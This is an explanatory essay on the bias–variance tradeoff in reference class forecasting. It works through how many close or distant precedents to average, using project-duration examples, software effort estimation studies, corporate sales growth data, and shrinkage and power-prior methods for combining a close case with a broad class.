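# Few Close Precedents or Many Distant Ones: The Bias–Variance Tradeoff in Forecasting AI

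## The choice between few and many precedents, and the two kinds of error

Reference class forecasting means predicting an outcome from the outcomes of similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s, and planners of large construction projects now use it to estimate costs. A forecaster must choose which past cases to count, and can either rely on one or two that closely resemble the case at hand or average many that resemble it loosely. Statisticians call the problem behind this choice the bias–variance tradeoff. A few close cases tend to give an estimate with little systematic error and a lot of chance error, while many distant cases tend to do the reverse.

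In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman traced the idea to a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making that he was writing with a group at the Hebrew University some fifty years earlier. He asked everyone to write down, independently, how long they would take to submit a finished book to the Ministry of Education. All the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how other groups had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven or eight years. He also rated Kahneman's group slightly below average.

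Kahneman thought the choice of comparison fairly obvious in that case, but much less so for a new film by a director who has already made several. The forecaster could look at the director's own films, which are closer but only a handful, or at similar films in the same genre. Kahneman advised looking at several classes and thinking harder if they disagree, and he expected the Oxford project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg to say the same. That leaves open how much weight each class deserves. Greenberg (2015), in a post for the website Clearer Thinking, wrote that one can consider more past projects that are less similar, or fewer that are more similar, and that the best balance is unclear.

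Forecasting AI involves the same choice. A forecaster estimating how quickly AI will change the economy can study the one or two technologies that look most like it, perhaps electricity or the computer, or average over dozens of inventions. A forecaster extrapolating a trend in AI performance can fit a line to the last two years of data or to the whole record.

### Splitting the error into bias and variance

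The *target case* is the one whose outcome the forecaster wants to predict. A *precedent* is a past case with a known outcome that the forecaster uses to predict it. A *reference class* is a set of past cases whose outcomes the forecaster summarises, for example by averaging them.

A precedent can mislead in two ways. Its outcome was partly luck: an author fell ill, or a reviewer happened to be quick. *Noise* is this chance scatter of a case's outcome around what one should have expected for that case, and σ (sigma) stands for its standard deviation, the usual measure of how wide the scatter is. The precedent may also differ from the target in what one should have expected from the start, because the book was longer, say, or the team less experienced. The *discrepancy* is the difference between the expected outcome of the precedent and that of the target case. If θ (theta) is the expected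 outcome of the target, then the outcome of precedent number i is

Yᵢ = θ + dᵢ + εᵢ

where dᵢ is the discrepancy and εᵢ (epsilon) the noise. Zhu (2022), in *K-Nearest Neighbor and the Bias-Variance Trade-Off*, starts from the same kind of model, in which an outcome is a function of a case's features plus noise that averages zero, and the task is to predict the value at a target point.

Suppose the forecaster averages some precedents to get an estimate T. If the histories of those precedents were rerun many times, with the same projects but fresh luck, T would differ from one rerun to the next. Let m be its average over all the reruns. The *bias* of the estimate is m − θ, its average error over the reruns. The *variance* is the average of (T − m)², which measures how much noise moves the estimate between reruns.

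Statistical bias is different from wishful thinking, which is a psychological bias. Greenberg describes students who estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They said 49 days on average and took 56. A reference class is a good remedy for this psychological bias, but it can introduce statistical bias if its members differ systematically from the target.

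The error of any single estimate is the sum of a chance part and a fixed part:

T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides gives (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)². Take the average over the reruns. The middle term drops out, because m − θ is the same number every time while T − m is as often above zero as below it, weighted by size, and averages exactly zero. The *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, is therefore

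mean squared error = bias² + variance

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) derives this identity for any method that learns from data and describes the two extremes. A curve that passes through every data point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals the full variance of the noise. Fixing the curve in advance, without looking at the data, eliminates the variance but probably leaves a large bias. The project manager who answers "two years" to every question about schedules is using the second method, and the stability of her forecasts is no evidence that they are right.

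When a forecast averages k precedents, its bias is the average of their k discrepancies, so discrepancies in opposite directions partly cancel. If the noise in each case is unrelated to the noise in the others, the variance is σ²/k, because the sum of k noise terms has variance kσ² and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k². Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe the resulting tradeoff for nearest-neighbour averaging, which means forecasting by the mean outcome of the k most similar past cases. Increasing k averages away more noise but brings in cases less similar to the target, which usually have larger discrepancies.

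### A worked example

Take a project whose expected duration the forecaster wants to estimate, and rank the past projects by similarity to it. Let durations scatter with σ = 6 months. Let the closest project match the target exactly in expected duration, the next one run a month longer on average, the one after that two months longer, and so on, so that the i-th nearest case has a discrepancy of i − 1 months. The average discrepancy of the nearest k cases is (k − 1)/2, which makes the mean squared error

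36/k + ((k − 1)/2)²

The table gives its value, in squared months, for several choices of k. The last two columns show the results with less noise and with smaller steps between neighbouring cases.

| Cases averaged (k) | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | The same with σ = 1 | The same with σ = 6 and steps of 0.1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 1.00 | 36.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 18.00 | 18.25 | 0.75 | 18.00 |
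| 5 | 4.00 | 7.20 | 11.20 | 4.20 | 7.24 |
| 10 | 20.25 | 3.60 | 23.85 | 20.35 | 3.80 |
| 20 | 90.25 | 1.80 | 92.05 | 90.30 | 2.70 |

With σ = 6 and steps of one month, using the five closest cases gives the smallest typical error, about 3.3 months (the square root of 11.2). The typical error is 6 months with the closest case alone and 9.6 with all twenty. Adding a second case removes 18 units of variance and adds only a quarter of a unit of squared bias. The fifth case barely reduces the error, since it removes 1.8 units of variance and adds 1.75 of squared bias. A sixth would increase the error, removing 1.2 and adding 2.25.

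In the other columns, the best k is much lower or much higher. When σ is only 1 month, there is little noise to average away, and two cases are enough. When σ is 6 months and each case differs from the next by a tenth of a month, the error is lowest at k = 20. The best k depends on the ratio of the noise to the step between cases. In this set-up, where the closest case matches the target perfectly, using that case alone is best only if σ is less than about 0.7 of a step. Geman and colleagues likewise expect the best k in many problems to lie between one case and all of them. The best k also depends on how many features a case must share with the target before it counts as close.

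These figures measure the distance to the target's *expected* duration. The actual duration also varies by chance, which adds another σ² = 36 to every mean squared error in the column for σ = 6 and one-month steps. The totals become 72 for one case, 47.2 for five and 128.05 for twenty. The ranking is unchanged, but even a forecaster who knew the expected duration exactly would face an error of 36. The Carnegie Mellon University notes give a general version of this result. As data become plentiful and the nearest cases match the target more closely, the error of an average of k neighbours approaches (1 + 1/k)σ². That is twice the unavoidable error with one neighbour, but only a tenth above it with ten.

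The same tradeoff applies to yes-or-no outcomes. Greenberg suggests judging whether a friend will cancel by looking at the last six plans with that friend. If the friend cancels half the time, the rate observed over six plans has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Using sixty plans with various friends would reduce that to about 6 points, but the estimate would be biased by any difference between this friend and the others.

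### Using the formula without knowing its inputs

The table takes σ and the discrepancies as given. A forecaster usually has to guess both, and someone with a single precedent has little basis for guessing σ. Knowing that one past project took 31 months doesn't show that it could easily have taken 25 or 37. With two precedents, the forecaster can estimate σ² as half the squared difference between their outcomes, but the estimate is poor. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the two cases have the same expected outcome, the estimate will be too low about two times in three. So an analogy with one well-chosen case can feel much firmer than it is. If Kahneman had known of only one other textbook group, and that group had finished in eight years, he would have had a fair idea of the duration but no hint that four groups in ten never finished. To judge how far to trust a close case,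 a forecaster has to estimate the noise from a wider set of cases.

A forecaster who used all twenty projects in the example and calculated the usual standard error from the scatter of their durations would typically get about 1.9 months, but the estimate is 9.5 months too high on average. The standard error misses this bias because the scatter among the precedents contains no information about how far their centre is from the target.

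Choosing close cases often keeps that distance small, but only under certain conditions. Two of these conditions, given in the Carnegie Mellon University notes, are that the expected outcome changes gradually as the features change and that there are enough cases for the nearest one to be truly near. The notes warn against using the method when the target sits in a region where no cases ever occur, because its nearest neighbour may be nothing like it. Unrecorded features are a further problem. Two teams writing textbooks can match in size, subject and experience while only one of them has a ministry that still wants the book. If the closest case in the worked example had a hidden discrepancy of 6 months, its mean squared error would double from 36 to 72, and the forecaster would see no difference in the data.

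*Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on when to rely on past cases, argues that reference classes work best when their members share the target's causal structure, meaning whatever produces the outcome. A textbook much like other textbooks easily meets this test. In their 2003 instructions for choosing a class, which Collins reproduces in *The outside view*, Lovallo and Kahneman ask planners to weigh similarities and differences on many variables and decide which matter most. They fairly call this a mixture of art and science, since someone has to make that judgement before the calculation can start. The judgement can go wrong even when the precedent is the earlier part of the same series. *Model Combination and Adjustment* gives the example of Moore's Law for serial speed, how fast a processor works through instructions one after another. The rule held for several decades but broke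 down in 2004, even though 2003 was an excellent precedent for 2005 on most features a forecaster would have thought to list.

It is also unclear what "variance" means for an event that happens only once. Geman and colleagues define it as an average over all the data sets of a given size that the same process could have produced. A researcher using artificial data can generate many such data sets and measure how much the estimate changes. Nobody can rerun the history of the textbook groups or of electricity. In these cases variance refers to imagined reruns, and its size depends on a judgement about what could have gone differently and by how much.

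How much of the error counts as bias and how much as variance also depends on what the reruns hold fixed. In the worked example, the precedents stay the same and only their outcomes vary by chance, so every difference between the precedents and the target counts as bias. If each rerun also drew a new set of precedents, part of that difference would vary between draws and count as variance. Two forecasters can therefore assign different variances to the same average without either making an arithmetic error. Philosophers disagree about how much accuracy over repetitions matters to someone who will make the forecast only once.

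## How many similar cases to average

Nearest-neighbour averaging is a way for a computer to forecast from similar cases. *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (Shepperd and Schofield, 1997) applied it to predicting, before a software project starts, how much work it will take. The forecaster first chooses features recorded for every past project, such as planned size, application type and programming language. Numeric features come in different units, so the forecaster rescales each one to run from 0 for the smallest past value to 1 for the largest. The distance between two projects is usually the square root of the sum of squared differences over all features, where a feature like programming language adds 0 to the sum if the projects match and 1 if they don't. The forecaster then ranks the past projects by distance from the target and averages the outcomes of the k nearest.

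Every step leaves room for judgement, and the similarity ranking can be badly wrong. Letchmunan, Roper and Wood's *Investigating effort prediction of web-based applications using CBR on the ISBSG dataset* describes an accounting system that took 8,580 hours to build. The nearest project by computed distance was a sales-contact system that took 47 hours, so the forecast with k = 1 was 47 hours. The second-nearest project took 11,372 hours and matched the target in application type, language, database and kind of development. It ranked lower because its size differed more from the target's, and the numeric features seemed to dominate the distance. The average of those two projects is about 5,709 hours, and the average of the nearest four is 4,845.

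In *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (2025), a retrospective with the same title as the original paper, Shepperd notes that one project with an extreme value distorts the rescaling by squeezing all the others into a narrow range. He also reports that using every available feature with equal weight generally gave worse forecasts than using a well-chosen subset, although finding that subset can take a lot of computation.

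### Why the nearest case may be far away

Write f(x) for the expected outcome of a case with features x. If the target has features x₀ and its k nearest neighbours have features x₁ to xₖ, the expected squared error in forecasting the target's actual outcome is

σ² + [(f(x₁) + … + f(xₖ))/k − f(x₀)]² + σ²/k

As before, the three terms are the unavoidable noise, the squared bias and the variance. The squared bias depends on how far away the neighbours are, which depends on the number of past cases, n, and the number of features that matter, d.

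Suppose the n cases spread evenly over a space in which every feature runs from 0 to 1. A cube around the target that holds k of them must fill a share k/n of the space, so each side has length (k/n)^(1/d). Suppose also that f is smooth, in the sense that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The part of the error that the forecaster can control is then, at worst and up to a constant factor,

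σ²/k + L²(k/n)^(2/d)

If we leave out σ and L, the variance is 1/k and the squared bias is (k/n)^(2/d). Setting them equal gives k = n^(2/(2+d)), so the squared error is proportional to 1/k, or n^(−2/(2+d)). The table shows the results for twenty past cases. It also shows how wide a cube must be to contain one case on average, and the factor by which the number of cases must grow to halve the squared error.

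| Features that matter (d) | k from the formula | Error factor | Share of each feature's range needed to find one case | Increase in cases needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 5% | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 55% | 11 times |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 74% | 64 times |

When ten features are relevant, even the nearest of twenty cases can easily differ from the target by a third of each feature's range on several features. So a forecaster who knows a lot about what drives the outcome can find it harder to name a close precedent than one who looks at only one feature.

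The column for k needs some caution because the formula shows how the best k grows as cases accumulate but leaves out constants that matter a great deal when n is only 20. If σ and L both equal 1, minimising the full sum gives a best k of about 6 for one feature, 5 for five and 6 for ten. With ten features, the nearest case is already so far away that including five more adds little bias. The rise in error with the number of features is more reliable. At those best values of k, the controllable error is 0.26 for one feature, 0.77 for five and 0.95 for ten.

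Meteorologists faced this problem when they tried to forecast the weather by finding a past day that looked like today. Van Den Dool (1994), in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, estimated the waiting time for a very close match. The US government climate site's article *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* reports his estimate as about 10³⁰ years for two atmospheric flow patterns that agree to within the error of observation. Requiring many features to match at once can produce numbers this large. For example, if two days have a one-in-ten chance of matching on each of thirty unrelated features, they have a one-in-10³⁰ chance of matching on all thirty. *The prediction of future from the past* likewise attributes the difficulty of forecasting from past analogues to the effective number of independent quantities that describe the system.

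The climate post forecasts El Niño and La Niña, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific, using six past cases that went on to develop in widely different ways. According to the post, a more sophisticated selection would have left nearly as much spread, because the record contains no close enough matches and any set of criteria leaves out some relevant information. Small differences between two states of a fluid also tend to grow with time, so even a case that matches well at the start can differ greatly by the date being forecast.

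### Copying the single nearest case

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, for yes-or-no outcomes and with unlimited data, a forecaster who copies the outcome of the nearest case makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible forecaster. This seems to favour using one precedent. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) gives the exact error rate that this method approaches as the data grows.

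Let p be the probability of a "yes" for cases with the target's features. Someone who knew p would predict the more likely outcome and be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. With unlimited data, the nearest case has practically the same features as the target, and so practically the same p. Copying its outcome gives a wrong forecast when one of the two cases is a "yes" and the other a "no", which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most twice the error rate of someone who knew p, because the smaller of p and 1 − p is that error rate and the larger is at most 1.

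If p is 0.9, the best forecaster is wrong 10% of the time and the copier 18%. The gap is widest at p = 0.75, where the error rates are 25% and 37.5%. Near p = 0.5, the copier does almost as well as the best forecaster, because nobody can do much better than chance.

This all depends on the nearest case having the same probability p as the target. If the target's probability is 0.9 but the nearest case's is 0.2, copying the nearest case's outcome gives a wrong forecast 74% of the time, more than seven times the minimum error rate of 10%. The theorem doesn't limit how often such mismatches occur with twenty cases, and the widths in the table above suggest that they can occur often when many features matter. Belkin and colleagues consider the single nearest case of little use for predicting quantities, such as hours or growth rates, when the noise is large.

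### Weighting the neighbours and choosing k from the data

A forecaster can also average several neighbours but give the closer ones more weight. *OSS effort estimation using software features similarity and developer activity-based metrics* (2021), a study of open-source software, multiplies the outcomes of the three nearest projects by 3, 2 and 1 and divides the total by 6. This weighting raises the variance from 0.33σ² for a plain average of three to (9 + 4 + 1)σ²/36, or 0.39σ². But with discrepancies of 0, 1 and 2 months, as in the project-duration example, it reduces the bias from 1 month to two thirds of a month. The study reports smaller errors with these weights than with equal ones, and its best results came from two neighbours.

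Forecasters usually choose k, or the weights, by leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove one past case, predict its outcome from the others, record the error and put the case back. They do this for every case at each value of k, then pick the k with the smallest average error. Shepperd and Schofield tested their method this way. Shepperd likes that the procedure involves no random splitting, so two researchers with the same data get the same result.

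Leave-one-out gives the same result every time, but with twenty cases that result can easily be wrong. If the noise is normal with variance σ², and each case's five nearest neighbours have the same expected outcome as the case itself, the expected squared error is 1.33σ² for k = 3 and 1.20σ² for k = 5. If one treats the twenty prediction errors as independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.18σ², which is larger than the true difference of 0.13σ². Leave-one-out would therefore pick the worse option about one time in four, and the forecaster would need about 150 cases before the true difference equalled two standard errors. It is easier to rule out k = 1, which has an expected squared error of 2σ² and would only occasionally score better than k = 5.

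Real outcomes are often much more uneven than normally distributed noise. In one set of 33 projects, Letchmunan and colleagues found that forecasts using four neighbours missed by an average of about 6.5 times the actual effort. One project, which took 47 hours but was forecast to take 6,950, accounted for about two thirds of that average. Removing it could change which k looks best.

The more options a forecaster compares, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one did well by luck. Ten features can form 1,023 subsets, and with twenty cases some useless subset will probably look good. Shepperd warns against selecting features using all the data and only then setting cases aside for testing, a common practice that hides this problem. The test cases have already influenced the rule, so the measured errors on them are too small.

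### Rules that reproduce every past outcome

In the project-duration example, the error fell and then rose as k increased, tracing a U. Despite this pattern, Belkin and colleagues show that a rule that reproduces every past outcome exactly, luck included, can still predict well. They were trying to explain why many machine-learning models, including neural networks, predict new cases well after fitting noisy training data almost perfectly.

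One of their rules is a weighted average of neighbours in which the weight of a past case grows without limit as the target gets closer to it. If the target has exactly the same features as a past case, the rule therefore returns that case's recorded outcome. Otherwise, several neighbours share the weight and their noise partly cancels. Belkin and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the rule's error shrinks as fast as any method's can. For the kind of relation described above, that is the same rate, n^(−2/(2+d)).

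Another of their rules divides the feature space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, with a past case at each corner. The forecast for a target is a weighted average of the outcomes at the d + 1 corners around it, with closer corners counting for more. Noise adds 2σ²/(d + 2) to the squared error, averaged over positions inside the triangle. This falls from two thirds of σ² with one feature to one sixth with ten, because the forecast draws on eleven cases instead of two.

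So a rule's perfect fit to past cases tells us little about its variance at a new target, which will rarely coincide with a past case. But neither rule supports relying on one precedent, because both average several cases at almost every point. With many features, the triangles become large and bias becomes a problem again, a difficulty that Belkin and colleagues say their results don't remove. Exact fitting also makes the rule give wrong answers in a small region around every past case with an unlucky outcome, and with enough data such regions turn up almost everywhere.

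### What the software studies found

Shepperd and Schofield's original test covered 275 projects across nine datasets. On every dataset, averaging analogous projects predicted effort at least as well as stepwise regression, a method that builds a formula by adding predictors one at a time. On two of the datasets, they also added past projects to the pool in random order, and accuracy began to level off once the pool held about ten.

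Looking back on the study, Shepperd regrets that he and Schofield had a preferred outcome, which he thinks may have influenced the analysis without their noticing, and that they reported their best results without showing how much accuracy varied. One later review counted nine papers in favour of analogy, seven in favour of regression and four with no clear difference, while another counted 36 comparisons for analogy and four against. Shepperd puts the usual number of analogous projects at two to five.

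Studies that vary k, the number of cases averaged, have found different best values. *A Comparison of Case-Based Reasoning Approaches to Web Hypermedia Project Cost Estimation* reports that one analogy worked best in one dataset and three in another. *Pareto Efficient Multi Objective Optimization for Local Tuning of Analogy Based Estimation* (2017) finds no consensus in the literature, and mentions a large replication in which k = 1 was most often the best.

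Chance could produce much of this disagreement. Letchmunan and colleagues drew random subsets from 67 web projects and tried every k from 1 to 7 on each subset. In one subset of 33 projects, the average relative error rose from below 1 with a single neighbour to about 6.5 with four. In another subset of 33, it fell from about 1.7 to 0.9 over a similar range. The best number of neighbours therefore appeared to be one or four, depending on which projects were drawn.

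Some researchers responded by letting k vary from project to project. *Analogy-based effort estimation* (2017), which Azzeh and Nassif had published in a journal in 2015, identifies in hindsight which k would have given the smallest error for each project in three datasets. The best k varied widely, which Azzeh and Nassif took as provisional evidence that a fixed k is far from optimal. *Learning best K analogies from data distribution for case-based software effort estimation* (2017) draws the same conclusion from the same kind of analysis. The inference is weak because even if k = 3 had the lowest expected error for every project, some other k would give the smallest error in most individual cases by chance.

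*A review and comparison of methods for determining the best analogies* (Chinthanet, Phannachitta and colleagues, 2016) supports this doubt. It compared eight methods by leave-one-out on nine datasets of 12 to 93 projects. Five of the methods used a fixed k from 1 to 5, and three adapted k to the data. Chinthanet and colleagues tested whether one method in each pair was significantly better than the other on each dataset, using five measures of error. Azzeh and Nassif's method won 6 of these comparisons and lost 105. The method with k = 3 had the best record, with 17 wins and no losses, and the paper suggests it for anyone who has to choose a single method.

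However, there is little evidence for that recommendation. The totals imply that nearly all the wins came against Azzeh and Nassif's method. Among the other seven methods, only four of some 945 comparisons showed a significant difference. With datasets of this size, the errors from one neighbour and from five were almost never significantly different. This is expected from the calculation for twenty cases, and it doesn't show that the choice of k is unimportant.

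Chinthanet and colleagues blame inconsistent data for the failure of the adaptive methods. In one dataset, several projects each required exactly 60 units of effort, but the nearest neighbours of five of them required 48, 324, 60, 50 and 42. A method that starts from the nearest neighbour and adds more distant ones will do badly when that neighbour is the project that required 324.

### Reference classes for company sales

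Company accounts provide far more cases than software projects do. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) used records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019 to forecast sales growth. For each firm and year, Theising formed a reference class of firms from earlier years and used the distribution of their growth rates as the forecast. Each class consisted of all firms in a preceding period, firms in the same industry, firms with similar sales, or firms that ranked close to the target on measures such as past growth and profit margin.

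To score a class, Theising computed the share of its members that grew no faster than the target firm did. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and half below 0.5. He measured how far the shares departed from an even spread at nine points and added up the gaps.

| Reference class | One year ahead | Three years | Five years |
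|---|---|---|---|
| Best class based on several measures | 0.0045 | 0.0146 | 0.0179 |
| Best class based on one measure | 0.0157 | 0.0290 | 0.0320 |
| All firms in the preceding period | 0.0454 | 0.0924 | 0.1428 |
| Firms with similar sales | 0.0516 | 0.1028 | 0.1600 |
| Firms in the same industry | 0.0653 | 0.1423 | 0.2136 |

Analysts commonly compare a firm with others in its industry, but this did worse than comparing it with every firm. Theising connects this with earlier research that found similar growth-rate distributions across very different kinds of firm. A narrower class helps only if its defining feature is related to the outcome. The gaps are small at one year, when even the industry classes miss by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the nine points. At five years they miss by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the best class.

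Adding more measures of similarity often made the forecasts worse. When Theising combined current accounts and market data with past growth and margins directly, the error was 1.7 to 3.7 times that of the best single measure. He got the best results by first compressing the measures into two or three composite scores and then looking for similar firms on those. This fits the theory, since compression leaves fewer dimensions in which a neighbour has to be close. His best classes also included firms that resembled the target on at least one score.

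These results can't show how many firms one should average to minimise squared error. Theising tested only calibration and set aside sharpness, which is how narrow the forecast distributions are. A class of all firms could be perfectly calibrated and still give an investor almost no information about a particular company. Broad classes may therefore look better here than they would on a measure that also rewards precision. Theising also tried 67,420 combinations of measures and methods for each forecast horizon and picked the best on the same backtest that supplies the scores, which makes the winners look somewhat better than they are. His classes had at least 20 members, and usually far more, so the study doesn't show whether one or two close precedents would have been enough.

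### Do people neglect variance?

Henry Brighton and Gerd Gigerenzer, who study simple rules of thumb in decision making, argue in *The bias bias* (2015) that people tend to worry too much about statistical bias and too little about variance. They point to marketing and finance, where simple models sometimes predict better than sophisticated ones, and recommend reducing variance by ignoring some information, such as the relative weights of different features.

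Part of this claim is well supported. A crude rule can beat a refined one when data are scarce, as the formulas above show, and Theising's trouble with extra measures is a practical example. But a simple rule doesn't always have low variance. *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, which also argues for rules of thumb, gives the example of business schools that teach through case studies so that managers can later recall a case like their own. Recalling a single case is about as simple as a method can be, but a plain average of past cases has its highest variance when it includes only one.

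The psychological part, that people underrate variance, is harder to establish. The software literature has some suggestive examples: Azzeh and Nassif attributed differences in the best k to the projects when luck alone could have produced them, and Shepperd admits to having reported typical accuracy without its variability. But a few researchers' mistakes are weak evidence about people in general. Showing a general tendency would require a setting where the best k is clear, to see whether people choose fewer cases than that. The software datasets don't provide one, because the tests could barely distinguish k = 1 from k = 5.

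Analysts prefer the industry classes in Theising's study, even though these give worse forecasts than the whole market. Chance error can't have been the main problem, even in a window of a few years, because the classes are large. The median one contained 2,646 yearly records over the full period. Analysts seem instead to introduce bias by assuming that firms in the same industry will grow alike.

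## Combining a close case with a broad class

A forecaster can combine a close case with a broad class instead of choosing between them, and a short formula gives the best weight for each. Let X be the estimate from the close case, with no bias and variance V. Let Y be the estimate from the broad class, with bias b and variance v, and suppose that the chance errors in X and Y are unrelated. The forecaster puts a weight w on the close case and the rest on the broad class:

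T = wX + (1 − w)Y

The bias of T is (1 − w)b and its variance is w²V + (1 − w)²v, so its mean squared error is

w²V + (1 − w)²(b² + v)

A larger w increases the first term and shrinks the second. The sum is smallest when wV = (1 − w)(b² + v), which gives

w = (b² + v)/(V + b² + v)

The best weight for each estimate is proportional to the mean squared error of the other. With these weights, the combined estimate has a mean squared error of V(b² + v)/(V + b² + v), which is smaller than that of either estimate alone.

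Suppose a close project's duration has σ = 6 months, so V = 36, and the broad class contains 36 projects with the same noise, so v = 36/36 = 1. Suppose also that the projects in the broad class run 4 months longer than the target on average. The mean squared error is 36 using the close project alone and 4² + 1 = 17 using the broad class alone. Combining them with the best weight on the close project, 17/53 or 0.32, reduces the error to 11.5.

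A common alternative is to weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. This is right when neither estimate is biased, but here it gives the close project a weight of only 1/37. The error is then 16.1, hardly better than ignoring the close project. The table shows the results of using the formula with a wrong guess about b.

| Bias the forecaster assumes (months) | Weight on the close case | Mean squared error if the true bias is 4 |
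|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 17.1 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 23.8 |

Combining the two estimates using a guess that is off by half in either direction still gives a smaller error than either estimate alone. A plain average also does better than both, with an error of 13.25. In general, equal weights beat the better of the two estimates whenever neither mean squared error is more than three times the other. Forecasters can often judge whether this condition holds without a good estimate of b.

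The derivation assumes that the close case is unbiased. If both the close case and the broad class run longer than the target, every weighted average of them does too, and this bias needs separate treatment.

### Learning the weight from other cases

The formula is useful to a forecaster who knows roughly how large the broad class's bias, b, is but not its direction. A forecaster who knew that the class ran exactly 4 months too long would subtract 4 months from its average and have little use for the close project.

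A hierarchical model estimates that typical size from the cases themselves. It assumes that every case in the class has its own expected outcome, and that these are scattered around a common mean with standard deviation τ (tau), the *between-case spread*. The forecaster also has a record for the target itself, such as the time its first stage took, which measures the target's expected outcome with noise variance σ². If the class is large enough to pin down the common mean, the squared distance between that mean and the target's expected outcome is τ² on average. Putting τ² in place of b² + v gives the weight on the target's own record:

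τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This is *partial pooling*, also called shrinkage because it pulls each case's own value towards the average. With σ = 6 months, the weight on the close case is 3% if τ is 1 month, 31% if τ is 4 and 80% if τ is 12. When the close case is a separate project, its likely difference from the target acts roughly like extra noise and lowers that weight.

To use this formula, the forecaster must know the common mean, σ and τ, and must have no reason to think the target unusual for its class. Separating σ from τ is the hard part. If each past project has only one recorded duration, those durations have a variance of τ² + σ², and the forecaster can't tell from the data how much comes from each term. For example, if the completion times of twenty textbook groups had a standard deviation of 7 months, that spread could come entirely from luck, in which case the weight on the target's own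 record should be zero, or entirely from differences in the groups' prospects, in which case it should be one. To separate the two, the forecaster needs either repeated outcomes for each case or a theory of how large the noise is.

Baseball has such a theory, and the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used it in the 1970s in what became the standard example of shrinkage. They took 18 players' batting averages (the share of attempts that produced a hit) from each player's first 45 attempts of the 1970 season and used them to forecast his average for the rest of the season. The mean of the 18 averages was 26.5%. For a player with that chance of a hit, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points over 45 attempts. The actual averages had a standard deviation of 7.0 points, so luck could account for nearly all of the differences between the players' averages.

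Efron and Morris therefore moved every average about four fifths of the way towards the common mean. They forecast 29% for Roberto Clemente, who had hit 40% so far and went on to hit about 35%. Over the 18 players, the total squared error was about three and a half times smaller than if they had used each player's own average.

*Mostly Beneficial Clustering* (Li, Peng and Rong, 2023) traces the theory to a 1956 paper by Charles Stein, whose pooling method has a smaller total expected error than estimating each mean from its own data. Although the total error falls, shrinkage can make the forecast for an unusual case much worse. With σ = 6 and τ = 4, the average squared error is 11.1 under partial pooling and 36 without it. But for a case whose expected outcome is 12 months from the mean, partial pooling gives an average squared error of 72. A manager with 18 players can accept a bad forecast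 for one of them in exchange for better forecasts overall. Someone forecasting a single event has no other forecasts to offset a bad one, and so has to decide whether the target is a typical member of its class.

### Borrowing from past patients

Medical researchers face the same choice when they design a drug trial. They compare patients who receive the new drug with a control group that does not, and they often have records of control patients from earlier trials. Using those records lets them give fewer new patients a placebo. But the earlier patients may have been sicker than the new ones or had worse general care.

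Suppose that 8 of 20 control patients in a new trial improve, or 40%, while 50 of 200 control patients improved in earlier trials, or 25%. Pooling the controls gives 58 of 220, or 26%. If 40% of the patients on the drug improve, the drug appears to have no benefit compared with the new controls, but appears to raise the improvement rate by 14 percentage points compared with the pool.

One compromise is the power prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that expresses the analyst's beliefs before seeing the new data. The power prior builds this distribution by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. In this example, that amounts to counting each past patient as a fraction a of a new one. With a = 0.1, the 200 past patients count as 20, of whom 5 improved, and the combined estimate is 13 of 40, or 32.5%.

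The power prior is closely related to the weighting formula. Counting the old data at a fraction a raises the variance of their average from v to v/a. The result is the best weight if v/a equals b² + v, so the right fraction is

a = v/(b² + v)

For the project example this is 1/17, so 36 distant projects should count about as much as two unbiased ones. The analyst still has to guess b, if only implicitly by choosing a.

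A robust prior lets the new data influence how much the old data count. The analyst mixes two distributions, one based on the old data at full weight and one so wide that it adds almost no information, and gives each a starting probability. The distribution that predicted the new data better then gains probability.

In the project example, the variance is 1 for the broad class and 36 for the close project. Suppose the analyst starts with 80% on history and 20% on a distribution centred on the same value with a standard deviation of 30 months. If the close project differs from the class average by 6 months, it gets a weight of about 10% in the combined forecast. That weight rises to 25% for a gap of 12 months, 75% for 18 and 95% for 24. A large enough gap therefore almost removes the influence of a badly mismatched history, whereas with a fixed weight the history would pull the forecast further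 from the close project as the gap grew.

The method is much worse at detecting moderate conflicts. A true bias of 4 months is hard to distinguish from noise when the gap has a standard deviation of about 6 months, so the weight will depend mostly on chance. Researchers running a trial can enrol more patients until the new data are precise enough to reveal the difference, but a forecaster with one close precedent can't add more cases like it.

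### Several sources at different distances

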